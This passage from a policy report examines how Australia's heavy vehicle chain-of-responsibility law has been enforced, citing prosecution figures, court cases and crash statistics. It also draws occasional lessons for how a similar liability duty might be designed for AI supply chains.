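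NHVR's published figures do not show clearly whether prosecutions have risen or fallen since. NHVR started 26 primary duty matters in 2022 and another 23 in roughly the first half of 2023, but charged 7 defendants in 2023–24 and 12 in 2024–25. If these figures measure the same thing, the latest rise of 71% was a partial recovery from a steep fall. But the fact sheet may be counting charges rather than defendants, and one company can face many charges. A Queensland operator in the sentencing table pleaded guilty to 37. In December 2023, an NHVR executive also put the number of primary duty prosecutions since 2018 at "more than 40", which fits poorly with a total of 63.

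NHVR also seems to have made less use of the measures it can take instead of a charge or alongside one. It accepted 15 enforceable undertakings in 2022 and four in 2024–25, and supervisory intervention orders fell from 63 in part of 2023 to 12 in 2024–25. Again, the counting rules may have changed, but if the falls are real, NHVR was not simply replacing prosecutions with undertakings.

### Why the operator is usually the defendant

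One reason is that NHVR's goals, as listed in its 2023 fact sheet, include a presumption that the operator is more liable than anyone else when a truck is too heavy, too large or badly loaded. This presumption is practical because the operator is easy to identify from the truck, controls where it goes and could have weighed it before departure. Section 96 of the HVNL also makes it an offence to permit someone to drive an overweight truck, so the reading from the scales is most of the evidence a prosecutor needs. A primary duty case against the loader would take far more evidence.

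NHVR's *Court outcomes* describes an April 2026 case of a truck stopped in New South Wales with one axle group at 107% of its limit. A forklift driver at a milk depot had put half the load in each trailer, and the truck's driver had not checked the weight. The court fined the company responsible for the truck A$10,000. NHVR's summary mentions no action against the depot.

NHVR could set the presumption aside if the evidence pointed to the depot, but investigators who start with the operator will mostly collect evidence about the operator. This fits poorly with section 26A, which ties responsibility to function and control. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to start with the company that deployed an agent. When an insurer's agent wrongly refuses a claim, the refusal is issued in the insurer's name, so the insurer is the easiest party to open a case against, even if the firm that fine-tuned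 the model caused the error.

The presumption does not explain everything, because it covers only weight, size and loading, while most of the sentencing table is about fatigue. In August 2024, Ray Hassall, NHVR's executive director for statutory compliance, offered further reasons in Big Rigs' *Committed to transparency in all our investigations*. He accepted that NHVR's priorities had not always led to reported court outcomes against off-road parties, and described the deterrent effect of such cases as "still a work in progress".

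Hassall's first explanation was delay, because a case that NHVR publishes today may go back to events two or three years ago. The sentencing table supports this: the court sentenced the consignor in April 2023, almost three and a half years after its truck rolled over in November 2019. Delay can explain why a recent crackdown has not yet shown up in the courts. It is less convincing for the years before 2023, when courts were already sentencing operators, whose prosecutions also take years.

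A party's willingness to cooperate also affects whether it is prosecuted. Hassall described an investigation in which an operator and an off-road party had both breached their duties. The off-road party was more willing to change its procedures, so NHVR gave it an improvement notice and prosecuted the operator. This is a sensible use of a prosecutor's time if the aim is safer conduct. But it may unintentionally favour big customers, because a national retailer has lawyers and safety managers who can promptly rewrite a procedure, while a haulier with three trucks may have nobody to spare. NHVR's headline total of 29 improvement notices is not broken down by role, so it is impossible to tell how often this happens.

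Few cases against parties off the road are prosecuted, probably because few reach the NHVR's lawyers. In 2022–23, compliance officers, investigators and state police referred 4,520 matters to the lawyers, who proceeded with charges in 97%. The rate could still be much lower for difficult primary duty cases, since a handful of them would barely change the overall percentage.

### Breaches that end without a prosecution

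Hassall also said that most of NHVR's dealings with industry, on and off the road, consist of information and education. Prosecution counts don't include the changes this leads to, such as a warehouse manager shortening the queue of trucks after attending a talk. In 2024–25 NHVR held 50 sessions on chain of responsibility for more than 1,250 executives and senior leaders, some of whom may well have made changes as a result.

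Yet education also takes place mainly at the roadside. NHVR recorded 9,763 hours of it while stopping trucks, or about three and a half minutes per stop, compared with 478 hours through industry events and its safety duties team. It has also begun to follow up businesses it considers high-risk. Risk scores improved for 96 of 171 such businesses after an intervention, which could be anything from a visit to a prosecution. But NHVR describes these businesses as operators, so the result is weak evidence about customers.

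The count of 12 covers only defendants NHVR itself charged, so it omits any action other authorities may be taking. For example, if a forklift injures a truck driver at a warehouse, the warehouse operator could be prosecuted under workplace safety law instead, and the case would appear in a different regulator's statistics.

We also cannot turn the counts into a rate. NHVR deals with 275,294 registered operators, but nobody keeps a register of consignors or consignees, and almost any business that sells or buys physical goods is one or the other. Without knowing how many there are, or how many of them break the law, we cannot say how low a rate one convicted consignor in more than three years represents.

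A low number of prosecutions could mean that customers mostly comply, or that nobody is investigating them. The spending figures make the second explanation at least as likely, so the low number is not good evidence of compliance. Drafters of a similar duty for AI could cheaply reduce this uncertainty by requiring the regulator to publish its charges, notices and undertakings every year, broken down by role. This would show whether the regulator was enforcing the duty against model developers and compute providers or only against the businesses that deploy agents.

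### The off-road investigation team

In December 2023 NHVR set up a team to investigate parties who do not drive. The team targets businesses that fail to manage their transport activities safely and those whose commercial requests cause drivers to speed or drive tired, according to Trucksales' *NHVR establishes new specialist investigative team* (2023). Hassall said at the time that it was "critical" for NHVR to focus more directly on parties other than operators and their directors.

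The team depends heavily on tips. NHVR runs a confidential telephone line for reporting dangerous practices, and Hassall said that the team's success would depend partly on the quality of callers' information. This reliance is probably unavoidable, since pressure to meet an impossible deadline is often applied in a phone call that no inspector hears. But a small haulier has an obvious reason not to report its largest customer. Even if NHVR never names the caller, a customer that uses only two hauliers may guess who it was.

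Calls have nevertheless increased, from 1,692 in 2022–23 to 1,797 in 2023–24 and 2,563 in 2024–25. The 2024–25 calls produced 1,199 reports, and NHVR investigated roughly 260 of them (about 22%) further. The line takes reports about operators as well as customers, so the increase does not necessarily mean more complaints about off-road parties.

There is little evidence of results. Eight months after the launch, Hassall wrote that NHVR was pleased with the team's early results and hoped to take more public enforcement action that year, but gave no figures. The number of defendants rose from 7 to 12 in the team's first full financial year. This is somewhat encouraging, but the five extra defendants could be a single company and four of its managers, and could all come from the trucking side.

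NHVR's published court outcomes for New South Wales include 31 cases between mid-November 2025 and early August 2026. None is a primary duty case, and the defendants all appear to be operators, vehicle owners or drivers. Twelve cases concern trucks that were too heavy or too large, and ten concern failures to give NHVR records or other information it had demanded. The rest involve licences, driving hours and work diaries, unsafe vehicles, and a crane fleet that lacked the required tracking.

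New South Wales is one of six participating jurisdictions, so the team may have had successes elsewhere. The consignor's case took almost three and a half years from accident to sentence. At that pace, an incident from the team's first month would reach sentencing around mid-2027.

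## What the prosecutions established

Among the defendants in the leading prosecutions, only the consignor sentenced in April 2023 clearly had no part in running the truck. A few others were concrete, scrap metal or earthmoving businesses, but prosecutors charged them over trucks they ran themselves.

### The timber consignor

In November 2019 a truck rolled over onto the island of a pedestrian crossing. It was carrying a 40-foot shipping container with 26 tonnes of imported plywood inside. Nobody died, which the sentencing notes put down to "sheer luck". NHVR charged the Victorian company that had consigned the plywood. NHVR's *Consignor convicted over pedestrian crossing rollover* (2023) lists what the company had failed to do:

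- follow its own chain of responsibility policy;
- tell its overseas suppliers what Australian safety rules required;
- obtain records and photographs of the packed and restrained load before it left the supplier;
- tell the driver and the haulier how the suppliers had restrained the load.

NHVR's sentencing table also lists the physical precautions that were missing, such as inflatable bags to fill the gaps, bars to stop the load moving and non-slip material underneath it. The company could hardly have fitted these itself, because the container presumably arrived already packed. NHVR argued that a consignor can use its contracts to make a supplier fit them.

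The company pleaded guilty to a category 2 offence, and the Melbourne Magistrates' Court fined it A$75,000 in April 2023. By then it had spent about A$150,000 on better procedures.

It was clearly practicable to email packing instructions or ask for photographs. It is much less clear whether a small importer would have to pay an inspector to open containers in a foreign port, or drop a supplier that ignored the instructions. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's AI model cannot watch the original training but can ask for records of it.

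### Bitumax and the missing scales

Bitumax, a Boral company that trades as Boral Asphalt, had hired trucks for roadworks. Neither one of these trucks nor the machine that loaded it had working, calibrated scales. According to NHVR's *Load properly or face the consequences, companies warned* (2019), the worker loading it was told to put in a set number of buckets, in the hope of staying within the weight limit. The truck was overweight when it was checked a short distance away. NHVR gives the excess as 120%, but it often describes trucks at 120% of their limit that way, so this one was probably about 20% over.

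The most damaging evidence was three of the company's own checklists, submitted in the five months to March 2018, in which someone who used the loading machine had asked for scales. None had arrived. Fully Loaded's *Load properly or face compliance consequences, NHVR warns* quotes the South Australian magistrate, Mark Semmens, calling this "wilful blindness". The company explained that its usual trucks, which had scales, were unavailable and that it had relied on the manufacturer's load limits. Semmens replied that it had to comply "no matter what vehicle is used or who owns it".

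The offence came under the law as it stood before October 2018, so the prosecutor did not have to prove a breach of the primary duty. Semmens started from a fine of A$16,500, or 30% of the maximum, and reduced it by 40% to A$9,900 for the company's guilty plea. He could not treat other trips as an aggravating feature because there was no evidence of what those trucks had weighed. The lack of scales was the company's fault, and it also meant that any earlier overloading could not increase the fine.

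Bitumax was only partly an off-road party, because it loaded the truck but apparently also employed the driver. The case is therefore a poor guide for a quarry or warehouse that loads somebody else's truck.

Courts had also rejected ignorance as an excuse under the older New South Wales law. Mondaq's *Lessons from recent chain of responsibility cases for road transport operators* describes a director of Doble Express who argued that he had left loading to a qualified depot manager. The court fined the company A$24,750 (90% of the maximum) and the director A$4,400. The article also mentions separate proceedings against a consignor, Air Liquide, so the timber company was not the first customer prosecutors pursued.

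### De Paoli Transport and its clean record

De Paoli Transport ran 32 trucks between Leeton, in rural New South Wales, and Brisbane, Sydney and Melbourne. Between May 2019 and March 2021 it did too little to train its drivers in managing fatigue or to check their speed and hours, though none of its trucks crashed in that time. George De Paoli, the sole director, scheduled the trips with Jonathan De Paoli. Flitcroft recounts that neither of them allowed for delays, used a working GPS system to check a driver's hours before assigning the next trip, or found out whether drivers had second jobs.

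All three defendants pleaded guilty, the company to a category 2 offence and the two schedulers to category 3 offences. Holding Redlich (2023) reports original fines of A$15,000 for the company, A$6,000 for George De Paoli and A$3,000 for Jonathan De Paoli. The NHVR appealed, and in December 2022 the New South Wales Supreme Court raised the company's fine to A$180,000 and each scheduler's to A$15,000.

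The appeal judge held that the first court had wrongly emphasised the absence of accidents instead of assessing the risk. The first court had also failed to give proper regard to deterrence or to consider the nature and extent of the failures. The judge did not give the clean record "any significant weight", but limited that remark to "the circumstances of this matter", so a clean record could still carry weight in another case.

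Belinda Hughes of the NHVR said in Truck & Bus News' *Court in the Act* that this was the first Supreme Court judgment on the primary duty. She also noted that the court had convicted a managing director as a scheduler, in line with the rule that duties depend on function rather than title. But the judgment concerns sentences after guilty pleas, so it is a stronger authority on how to punish a breach than on what counts as one.

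A fatal crash does not guarantee a large fine either. In February 2023 a Victorian court fined the owner of a three-vehicle business A$2,000, without a conviction. According to NHVR's notes, the investigation began after one of the business's trucks collided with a utility vehicle, whose driver died. The owner had left drivers to manage their own fatigue without guidance or training. The charge was only category 3, and the owner appealed against the fine and lost.

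### The Eastern Freeway case

On 22 April 2020 Mohinder Singh, a driver for Connect Logistics, veered into the emergency lane of Melbourne's Eastern Freeway and killed four police officers who had stopped a speeding Porsche. Singh was exhausted and high on methamphetamine. The New Daily's *‘Deceitful and deliberate’* (2024) reports that he pleaded guilty to culpable driving and was serving 18 and a half years in prison.

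Victoria Police spent about a year and a half investigating the company that operated the truck. In September 2021, the NHVR charged the company, its managing director, its national operations manager and its state manager with category 1 and 2 offences (Prime Mover, *NHVR to prosecute Chain of Responsibility charges*, 2021). Victorian prosecutors brought a separate case against Singh's supervisor.

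The investigation found fatigue breaches across more than 800 shifts, according to HVIA's *Landmark CoR case a warning to transport bosses*. The supervisor had checked and endorsed over 500 of them. Senior managers had also approved false timesheets, made out in other employees' names to avoid detection. *Will I be in chains?*, by the law firm Macpherson Kelley, adds that a major client had sent the company critical "non-conformance reports" about repeated fatigue breaches.

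| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Logistics | Trucking company | Pleaded guilty; fined A$2.31 million and barred from transport for 12 months (November 2023) |
| Corey Matthews | Managing director | Fined about A$22,000, with a supervisory order (November 2023) |
| Cris Large | National operations manager | Pleaded not guilty; convicted in category 1; three years in prison (January 2024); appealed |
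| Simiona Tuteru | Supervisor | Pleaded guilty to one offence; 200 hours of unpaid community work (early 2024) |
| State manager | Manager | Charged in September 2021; outcome unclear |

The company's fine would have been A$2.8 million without its guilty plea. Hughes called the fine the highest the NHVR had ever seen under the HVNL, according to Big Rigs' *Connect Logistics fined $2.3m for serious chain of responsibility breach* (2023). Big Rigs reported Matthews's fine as A$22,000, while Macpherson Kelley reported it as A$22,500.

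Large's conviction is the most useful legally, because he disputed the charge through a six-week hearing. The court found that he was himself a party in the chain, as an operator, according to NHVR's *Taskforce Paragon* (2023). A manager can therefore owe the primary duty personally, even if he works in an office in a different state from the truck. Hamilton Locke's *Legal Update* gives his minimum time in prison as 12 months. A day after the sentence, he was out on bail and appealing his conviction and sentence, according to AutoExec's *Twist for trucking boss jailed over deadly Eastern Freeway crash* (2024). The result of that appeal is unclear, so his three-year sentence may not be final.

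The supervisor, Tuteru, initially faced four manslaughter charges and 72 charges under the HVNL, but prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges about six days before the trial. In March 2023 Justice Lex Lasry permanently halted the case, calling the prosecutors' conduct a "glaring and oppressive misuse of the court process", according to Cranbourne Star News' *Truckie boss's case thrown out* (2023). Tuteru still pleaded guilty later that year to a single category 1 offence.

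The evidence against Tuteru was more direct than that against anyone else. A colleague had texted him with concerns about Singh's condition, according to OHS Reps' *Supervisor sentenced over fatal truck incident*. The Nightly's *Eastern Freeway crash trucking boss Simiona Tuteru walks free on community order* describes him placing his hands on Singh's head, reciting a prayer and then asking him to take out a load. Yet Tuteru avoided prison while a more distant manager did not. The victims' families were furious, according to AAP's *Anger at justice system as truckie boss avoids jail*. Because the two men entered different pleas before courts in different states, and Tuteru's court took account of his financial losses, their sentences are a poor guide to which of them was more responsible.

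The client noticed the tired drivers and complained, which the law is presumably meant to encourage customers to do. Its complaints later helped to show that Connect knew the drivers were tired. None of the defendants in the table worked for the client, but no court has said whether a customer that keeps complaining must at some point switch to another supplier. The same question would arise for a business that reports faults to its AI supplier and keeps using the product.

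### Convictions without a crash

In April 2021 NHVR officers stopped a truck belonging to a Melbourne scrap metal company and found it at just over 120% of its weight limit. They then looked at the previous loads. Truck & Bus News' *Intense Scrap* reports 69 overloads over two years, 24 of them at least a fifth over the limit. The company pleaded guilty to a category 1 offence and was fined A$180,000. Its three directors admitted failures of due diligence and were fined A$8,500, A$7,000 and A$7,000.

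The company admitted recklessness, so the prosecutor did not have to prove it at trial. But with 69 overloads recorded, the directors would have struggled to argue that nobody had seen the risk. NHVR's *Case learnings* (2024), which appears to concern this company, advises that a basic policy and regular meetings are not enough without further action. The outcome also matches the "upstream" example in NHVR's annual report. If the two are the same case, the upstream party was running its own truck.

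The large Queensland fine came from a case in the least serious category. Over five weeks, eight drivers for one operator committed 193 fatigue breaches, 83 of them at the critical level. The company's staff altered at least 31 of the 40 weekly worksheets the drivers filled in, so the company knew what hours its drivers were working. In July 2023 a court fined it A$1.2 million, although the sentencing notes record that it had limited means to pay.

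The size of the Queensland company's penalty probably owes a lot to how prosecutors framed the case. They brought 37 charges, and the penalty averaged about A$32,000 per charge. Four months later, a New South Wales court dealt with an operator whose four drivers had committed 543 offences, mostly speeding. That operator faced one charge and paid A$65,000. The cases differed in other ways too, since the Queensland company had made its conduct worse by altering the worksheets. Even so, anyone drafting a similar duty for AI should decide whether an agent's repeated bad decisions count as one breach or many.

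### Manufacturers and builders that ran their own trucks

Two cases from 2025 and 2026 concern businesses outside the haulage industry. In October 2020 a driver for a concrete manufacturer died when his truck failed to take a bend and hit a tree. NHVR (2025) found that five of the truck's eight wheel brakes and its emergency brake did not work. Inspectors then found defects in 21 of the company's 22 vehicles. A court fined the director A$42,000. The company pleaded guilty to a category 1 offence and was to be sentenced later.

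In the other case, a truck driver for a Sydney earthmoving company hit a car in November 2021, killing the car's driver and seriously injuring a passenger. The truck driver had been seriously ill for years, needed oxygen around the clock and took a family member along on work trips. The company admitted backdating its safety manuals during the investigation. NHVR (2026) reports that the company was found guilty of a category 2 offence and fined A$1.2 million, and that both the finding and the fine stood after appeals ended on 10 June 2026. For the next 12 months, all staff and contractors need medical clearance or a fitness assessment before driving a heavy vehicle for the company.

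An excavation contractor, Ghossayn Group, also received fines for a safety duty offence and two severe overloading breaches, according to Truck & Bus News' *Green Machine Hands Over Plenty of Green Folding*. None of these three businesses sells transport, and each might easily have hired a haulier instead. The evidence against them came from their own brakes, drivers and manuals. If they had hired a haulier, the haulier would have held most of that evidence.

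In February 2022 a Victorian court fined a company A$50,000 and its director A$30,000 for leaving drivers to manage their own fatigue, a problem police had pointed out to them in 2018. By the time of sentencing the company had sold its trucks and was hiring freight companies, which NHVR's notes describe as "removing themselves as an operator/employer". It presumably still owes a consignor's duty, but it has moved from the role that prosecutors charge most often to one they hardly ever charge. A rule that applies to every party in the chain should not give companies a reason to make that move.

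### Reduced charges and missing cases

Some charges were reduced before sentencing. One Victorian operator left the keys in a truck for a driver to collect, without meeting him or checking whether he was fit to drive. A crash in November 2018 killed two people in another vehicle. The operator was initially charged with a category 1 offence, but negotiated a guilty plea to a category 2 offence and paid A$50,000.

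At a set of traffic lights, a two-tonne steel beam slid forward on a South Australian company's truck, smashed the cab's rear window and seriously injured the driver. NHVR's *Case learnings* (2023) describes what appears to be the same case, in which nobody had made sure that staff completed the checklist for the load before the truck left the depot. The company's fines totalled A$217,000, but it was insolvent and the court reduced them to zero. This was the case in which NHVR withdrew its charges against a director.

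NHVR's sentencing table lists only sentences, so it contains no acquittals. NHVR's New South Wales court outcomes, going back to early November 2023, include no safety duty charges. But they also omit Connect's record fine and Large's prison sentence, which Sydney courts imposed in that period, so other off-road parties may have been convicted without appearing there.

### How long a judgment takes

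| Case | Event | Judgment | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitumax | Between March and September 2018 | August 2019 | About 1 to 1½ years |
| De Paoli Transport | Offences ended March 2021 | December 2022, on appeal | 1 year 9 months |
| Timber consignor | November 2019 | April 2023 | 3 years 5 months |
| Connect Logistics | April 2020 | November 2023 | 3 years 7 months |
| Earthmoving company | November 2021 | June 2026, after appeals | 4 years 7 months |
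| Concrete manufacturer's director | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |

Breaches of a fixed limit are much quicker to prosecute. One company was sentenced on 4 August 2026, four months after its truck failed a weight check on 1 April. Bitumax, under the older law, was partly a case of this kind. Investigation explains some of the difference. In the Eastern Freeway case, the police took about 17 months to charge anyone, and the company's case then took another 26 months even though it pleaded guilty.

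Three to five years is a long time to wait for a judgment, even in trucking, where vehicles and risks change slowly. By then, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model in question several times. The judgment could still punish the company and clarify the law, but it would come too late to change how that model behaved.

### What prosecutors could prove

Most of these cases depended on records that the defendant or its staff had made. The timber company had a policy it did not follow. Bitumax had on file three requests for scales, the Queensland operator had its altered worksheets, and Connect had its endorsed shifts. These records let the prosecutor show what the company knew, without having to argue about what a sensible company ought to have suspected.

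Destroying records does not reliably protect a company from penalties. After a crash in South Australia, police asked a trucking company for its records, and the company put them in a bath of weed killer. Investigators still established that the company had fatigue policies but mostly ignored them. In October 2022 a court fined the company A$84,000 and its owner A$14,000, and barred the owner from the industry for a year.

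A policy does not protect a company if it does not address the actual problem. In November 2025 a company contested a charge over a trailer that was 20 centimetres too wide, and gave the court extensive policies, procedures and training materials to show it had a reasonable excuse. The magistrate noticed that none of them mentioned width and that the drivers had received no formal refresher training. The bins on the trailer had also failed many times before. The fine was only A$3,000, and the offence was not a breach of the safety duty, but the case is a rare example of a court comparing a company's documents with what had gone wrong.

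### The untested question of commercial pressure

None of these cases depends on what a customer paid or how soon it wanted its goods. The timber company failed to pass on information, but there is no suggestion that it hurried anyone. In the Eastern Freeway case, the only customer mentioned in the evidence had complained about tired drivers. The cases also don't establish how long a warehouse may keep a truck waiting.

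The Queensland case comes closest to the economic argument for chain of responsibility. The company paid its drivers by the hour, so they earned more by working longer, and according to the sentencing notes it therefore had to monitor their hours actively. This complicates the coroners' old complaint about payment by the trip or the kilometre, since hourly pay can also encourage drivers to break the law. But the employer set the hourly rate, and the case does not cover what any customer was paying for the freight.

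A case against a customer for pressuring a haulier would be harder to prove, even with an email or testimony about a phone call as evidence. The prosecutor would still have to show that the customer should have known the schedule was unsafe. The defence would point out that the haulier accepted the schedule, and perhaps that other hauliers had managed the same run lawfully.

In July 2026 Paul Alsbury, the NHVR's head of statutory compliance, was still asking operators and drivers to report "dangerous commercial pressures" from off-road parties. Until such a report leads to a contested case, customers can rely only on the wording of the statute to judge how hard they may bargain.

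## Whether the law changed safety or customers' behaviour

There is no good evidence that chain of responsibility has made Australian roads safer, although the best study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Some customers have changed their contracts in response to the law, but it is much less clear whether they have changed their prices or deadlines.

### Deaths and crashes

The simplest measure is the number of people killed in crashes involving heavy vehicles, whoever was at fault. *Road deaths in crashes involving heavy vehicles* (2026), a bulletin from BITRE, the federal government's transport statistics bureau, gives combined totals for trucks and buses from 2021. An earlier edition lists trucks and buses separately for 2015 to 2020, so the table shows their sum for those years. These sums may be slightly too high, because a death in a crash between a truck and a bus counts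 twice.

| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 212 |
| 2016 | 209 |
| 2017 | 219 |
| 2018 | 180 |
| 2019 | 205 |
| 2020 | 183 |
| 2021 | 185 |
| 2022 | 182 |
| 2023 | 220 |
| 2024 | 197 |
| 2025 | 210 |

Deaths were about as high in 2025 as in 2015, and in between they sometimes rose or fell by nearly 40 in a year. For the financial year 2024–25, NHVR reported 190 deaths, which it called a slight decrease. BITRE's *Heavy Vehicle Road Deaths Australia Quarterly Bulletin* (2025) counts 205 deaths in 190 crashes, both more than the year before. NHVR may have mistaken the number of crashes for the number of deaths, or used an earlier count that the states later revised.

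In the year to March 2026, BITRE counted 225 deaths in crashes involving heavy vehicles, up from 184, while deaths in other crashes fell by 1.8%. Most of the increase was in New South Wales, where deaths rose from 44 to 78. On rural roads, deaths rose from 59 to 63 in 2025–26, according to Beef Central's *Heavy vehicle regulator issues plea after jump in deaths* (2026). The safety duties stayed the same throughout the year to March, so the 22% increase in total deaths must have had other causes. If deaths can rise that much in a year for unrelated reasons, the law's effect would have to be very large to show up in these totals.

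Deaths also depend heavily on people the law does not cover. In 2017 the other driver was at fault in 83% of fatal crashes between a heavy vehicle and another vehicle, according to *National Transport Regulatory Reform* (2020), a review by the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser. Giving truck drivers more time for deliveries would not stop a car from crossing the centre line. The heavy vehicle's driver was at fault in 65% of serious crashes where nobody died, so injuries are probably a better test of the law than deaths.

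On that broader measure, safety has improved. The Productivity Commission found that heavy vehicle crashes causing injury or death fell by about 40% per kilometre travelled between 2009 and 2019. It thought the likely causes were ones that affect all vehicles, such as better roads and new safety technology. The rate does not adjust for the weight of freight carried, so it leaves out any crashes avoided because larger trucks need fewer trips to do the same work. The Commission estimates that 80 trips by an A-double, a large truck combination, can replace 100 by the more common B-double.

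Speeding is more directly connected to deadlines. According to HVIA's *Report reveals top causes of truck crashes*, inappropriate speed accounted for 13.8% of the losses recorded by the insurer NTI in 2019 and 8.6% in 2024. We would expect a fall like this if customers had relaxed their deadlines. But satellite tracking or stricter employers could also have caused it, and a share of losses can fall because other kinds of loss have grown.

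### Roadside inspections and risk scores

Trucks are in better mechanical condition than they were a decade ago. In NHVR's national roadworthiness survey, 55% of the vehicles and trailers inspected passed in 2016 and 75% in 2024. NHVR describes the 2024 result as stable since the previous survey in 2021, so most of the improvement came before then. The proportion with at least one defect actually rose slightly between 2021 and 2024, from 31% to 33%. (The two 2024 figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because a vehicle with a minor defect can still pass.)

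The timing fits the primary duty, which began in 2018, but it also fits the years when the NHVR was taking over roadside inspections from the states. Operators who expected inspections had good reason to fix their brakes. Newer trucks may have helped too, though the average age of the fleet is still almost 16 years. The most common defects were in brakes, followed by lights and reflectors. Operators are mainly responsible for these, so the survey could show a great improvement in maintenance even if no customer had changed its behaviour.

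NHVR's count of higher-risk businesses has a different weakness. Of the 171 businesses it followed, 96 improved their risk scores after an intervention. NHVR recalculates the scores every quarter and counts any decrease on the relevant safety issue as an improvement. But it chose these businesses because their scores were bad, and a business that has just had an unusually bad quarter will often do better in the next one whatever the regulator does. To find out how much the interventions achieved, NHVR would need to compare the 171 with similar businesses it left alone. Still, 75 of the 171 did not improve, which suggests that scores do not fall automatically after an intervention.

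### The comparison with Western Australia and the Northern Territory

Since Western Australia and the Northern Territory never joined the HVNL, they offer a possible comparison group. The Productivity Commission's *Analysing transport safety outcomes and heavy vehicle productivity*, an appendix to its 2019 draft report, used them to estimate the law's effect. The method, called difference-in-differences, is in its simplest form a subtraction:

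effect of the HVNL = change in crash rate in HVNL states − change in crash rate in Western Australia and the Northern Territory

If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference left after the subtraction is the effect of the law. The Commission used quarterly figures from 2008 to 2017 for crashes causing injury or death, and treated the HVNL as starting at the beginning of 2014. Its preferred version of the analysis also allowed each state its own trend and adjusted for changes in traffic and population. As a check, it compared heavy vehicles with other vehicles inside the HVNL states.

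| Comparison | Estimated effect (crashes per billion km) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All heavy vehicles, against WA and NT | −8.87 | 20.94 |
| Articulated trucks, against WA and NT | −13.39 | 27.80 |
| Rigid trucks, against WA and NT | +0.19 | 24.52 |
| Fatal crashes only, against WA and NT (yearly figures) | +7.99 | 5.12 |
| Heavy vehicles against other vehicles, HVNL states only | −1.04 | 10.58 |

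None of these estimates is statistically significant. In a simpler version of the analysis, without separate state trends, the law appeared to greatly reduce crashes among articulated trucks and to increase them among rigid trucks by nearly as much. Once the Commission allowed for trends already under way, the effect on rigid trucks almost vanished. The effect on articulated trucks shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

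Despite this result, the HVNL may have had an effect. The first estimate is about 5% fewer crashes, but its standard error is more than twice that size. The usual range of two standard errors either side runs from a reduction of more than a quarter to an increase of almost a fifth. A real reduction of 10% would probably have gone undetected.

More importantly, the study provides very little evidence about chain of responsibility itself. Four of the five HVNL states had adopted the model law by 2008, so in 2014 most trucks in the HVNL group moved from one version of the rule to another. The comparison group, Western Australia and the Northern Territory, then changed its own rules during the study period, and the Commission lists new chain of responsibility laws among the changes. If such laws work, they would have made the comparison group safer and the HVNL look less effective. The comparison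 with cars avoids this problem, but new safety technology may have helped trucks and cars to different degrees.

The data also stop in December 2017, ten months before the primary duty began. The Commission could not study crashes caused by fatigue, the kind most closely linked to deadlines and queues, because the states recorded fatigue inconsistently. The same method could be more informative for the years around October 2018, provided Western Australia's rules stayed roughly the same. Governments could avoid much of this difficulty with an AI law by recording incidents in a common format before the duty starts, and by starting it at different times in different industries.

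The Commission's final report similarly said it could not separate the effect of the national laws from that of better technology and roads, though it expected some changes to bring benefits later. NHVR (2020) welcomed the report and emphasised its findings of better safety and fewer crashes, but Greg Forbes of HVIA, an industry association, thought most of the gains probably came from roads and vehicle technology rather than the regulatory reforms.

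A better answer may be years away. The National Transport Commission's *Reforms to Heavy Vehicle National Law Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2024) sets out a plan to evaluate the outcomes of the latest reforms after five years or more, which means 2031 at the earliest, counting from August 2026.

### How customers responded

The clearest evidence that customers changed their behaviour is the Productivity Commission's finding that some imposed unnecessary and expensive requirements on hauliers to limit their own liability. The Commission also found that many operators and customers were unsure what chain of responsibility required of them. It does not say how many customers imposed such requirements, and it relied partly on submissions from the industry, but the finding suggests that the law has influenced businesses that prosecutors hardly ever charge.

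It is unclear whether this made anyone safer. A haulier with five large customers may have to answer five questionnaires about the same brakes, and answering them does not give its drivers more time to rest. Government News' *Heavy vehicle law prioritises box ticking over safety* reports that the Commission, in its draft, criticised the HVNL as a whole for encouraging businesses to tick boxes instead of managing risks.

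One reply is that this kind of paperwork protects customers less than they may think, because a contract cannot transfer the primary duty and a prosecutor can use a policy that nobody follows as evidence. Some paperwork is also useful, such as the packing instructions and photographs that were missing in the timber consignor's case.

Uncertainty is part of the problem, because a customer that does not know how much checking is enough has a reason to ask for too much. The Commission therefore wanted NHVR to publish "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods that businesses could adopt knowing that the methods satisfied the law. Businesses that preferred another method could have it accredited at their own expense. The present codes of practice partly serve this purpose, but they do not let a customer be certain that it has done enough.

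Critics also argue that the law leaves powerful customers free to set prices and deadlines. The Transport Workers' Union's *Largest ever road transport strikes for a fair future*, issued for a 24-hour strike on 10 September 2026, blames large clients such as Aldi and Amazon for driving down standards. It says that many companies pay 10 to 30% less than others. The union made these claims during a dispute, but the industry does have little financial room for error. Belzer and Peetz (2024) report in *The effects of innovation in regulation outside the direct employment relationship* that the profit margin in road freight is at least two-thirds below the national figure. They also find that about one truck driver in five is now a contractor or owner-driver, up from one in eight a decade ago.

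The law's defenders can answer that the HVNL already prohibits contracts that would make drivers speed or work while exhausted, and that a low price is not dangerous in itself, since a haulier may be cheaper because it is efficient. Retailers are also not the main direct buyers of road freight. In the national accounts for 2021–22, which Belzer and Peetz use, retail bought 6.3% of it, while other road transport businesses bought 9.3%, more than any other industry. The customer putting pressure on a small haulier is therefore often a bigger haulier. But these figures record only direct purchases, and the bigger haulier may itself be working for a retailer. The critics are right that the HVNL does not regulate prices, and prosecutors have yet to show in court that it can deal with a dangerous deadline.

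The remaining criticism is that the burden falls on small operators. A large haulier can assign an employee to the questionnaires, while an owner-driver has to fill them in after work. The Productivity Commission worried that big buyers could use such requirements to exercise market power and reduce competition among hauliers. It could not tell whether the national reforms had raised or lowered compliance costs overall. It proposed letting operators choose between simple fixed rules and more flexible systems, including ready-made ones pre-approved by the regulator. This would make the regulator's requirements easier to meet, but customers could still insist on their own questionnaires.

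### Regulating pay and contract terms

Some researchers and the union favour the more direct remedy of setting minimum rates, so that drivers can earn a living without speeding or skipping rest. The case for this depends on whether better pay makes drivers safer. Belzer and Peetz cite a study which found that 10% higher compensation for drivers was associated with about 9% fewer crashes, other factors being equal. Another study suggested that drivers work towards a target income, and that reaching it takes too many hours. If so, higher rates would let them stop earlier. Belzer and Peetz wrote their report for TEACHO, a transport training and audit body, and the union hosts it on its website.

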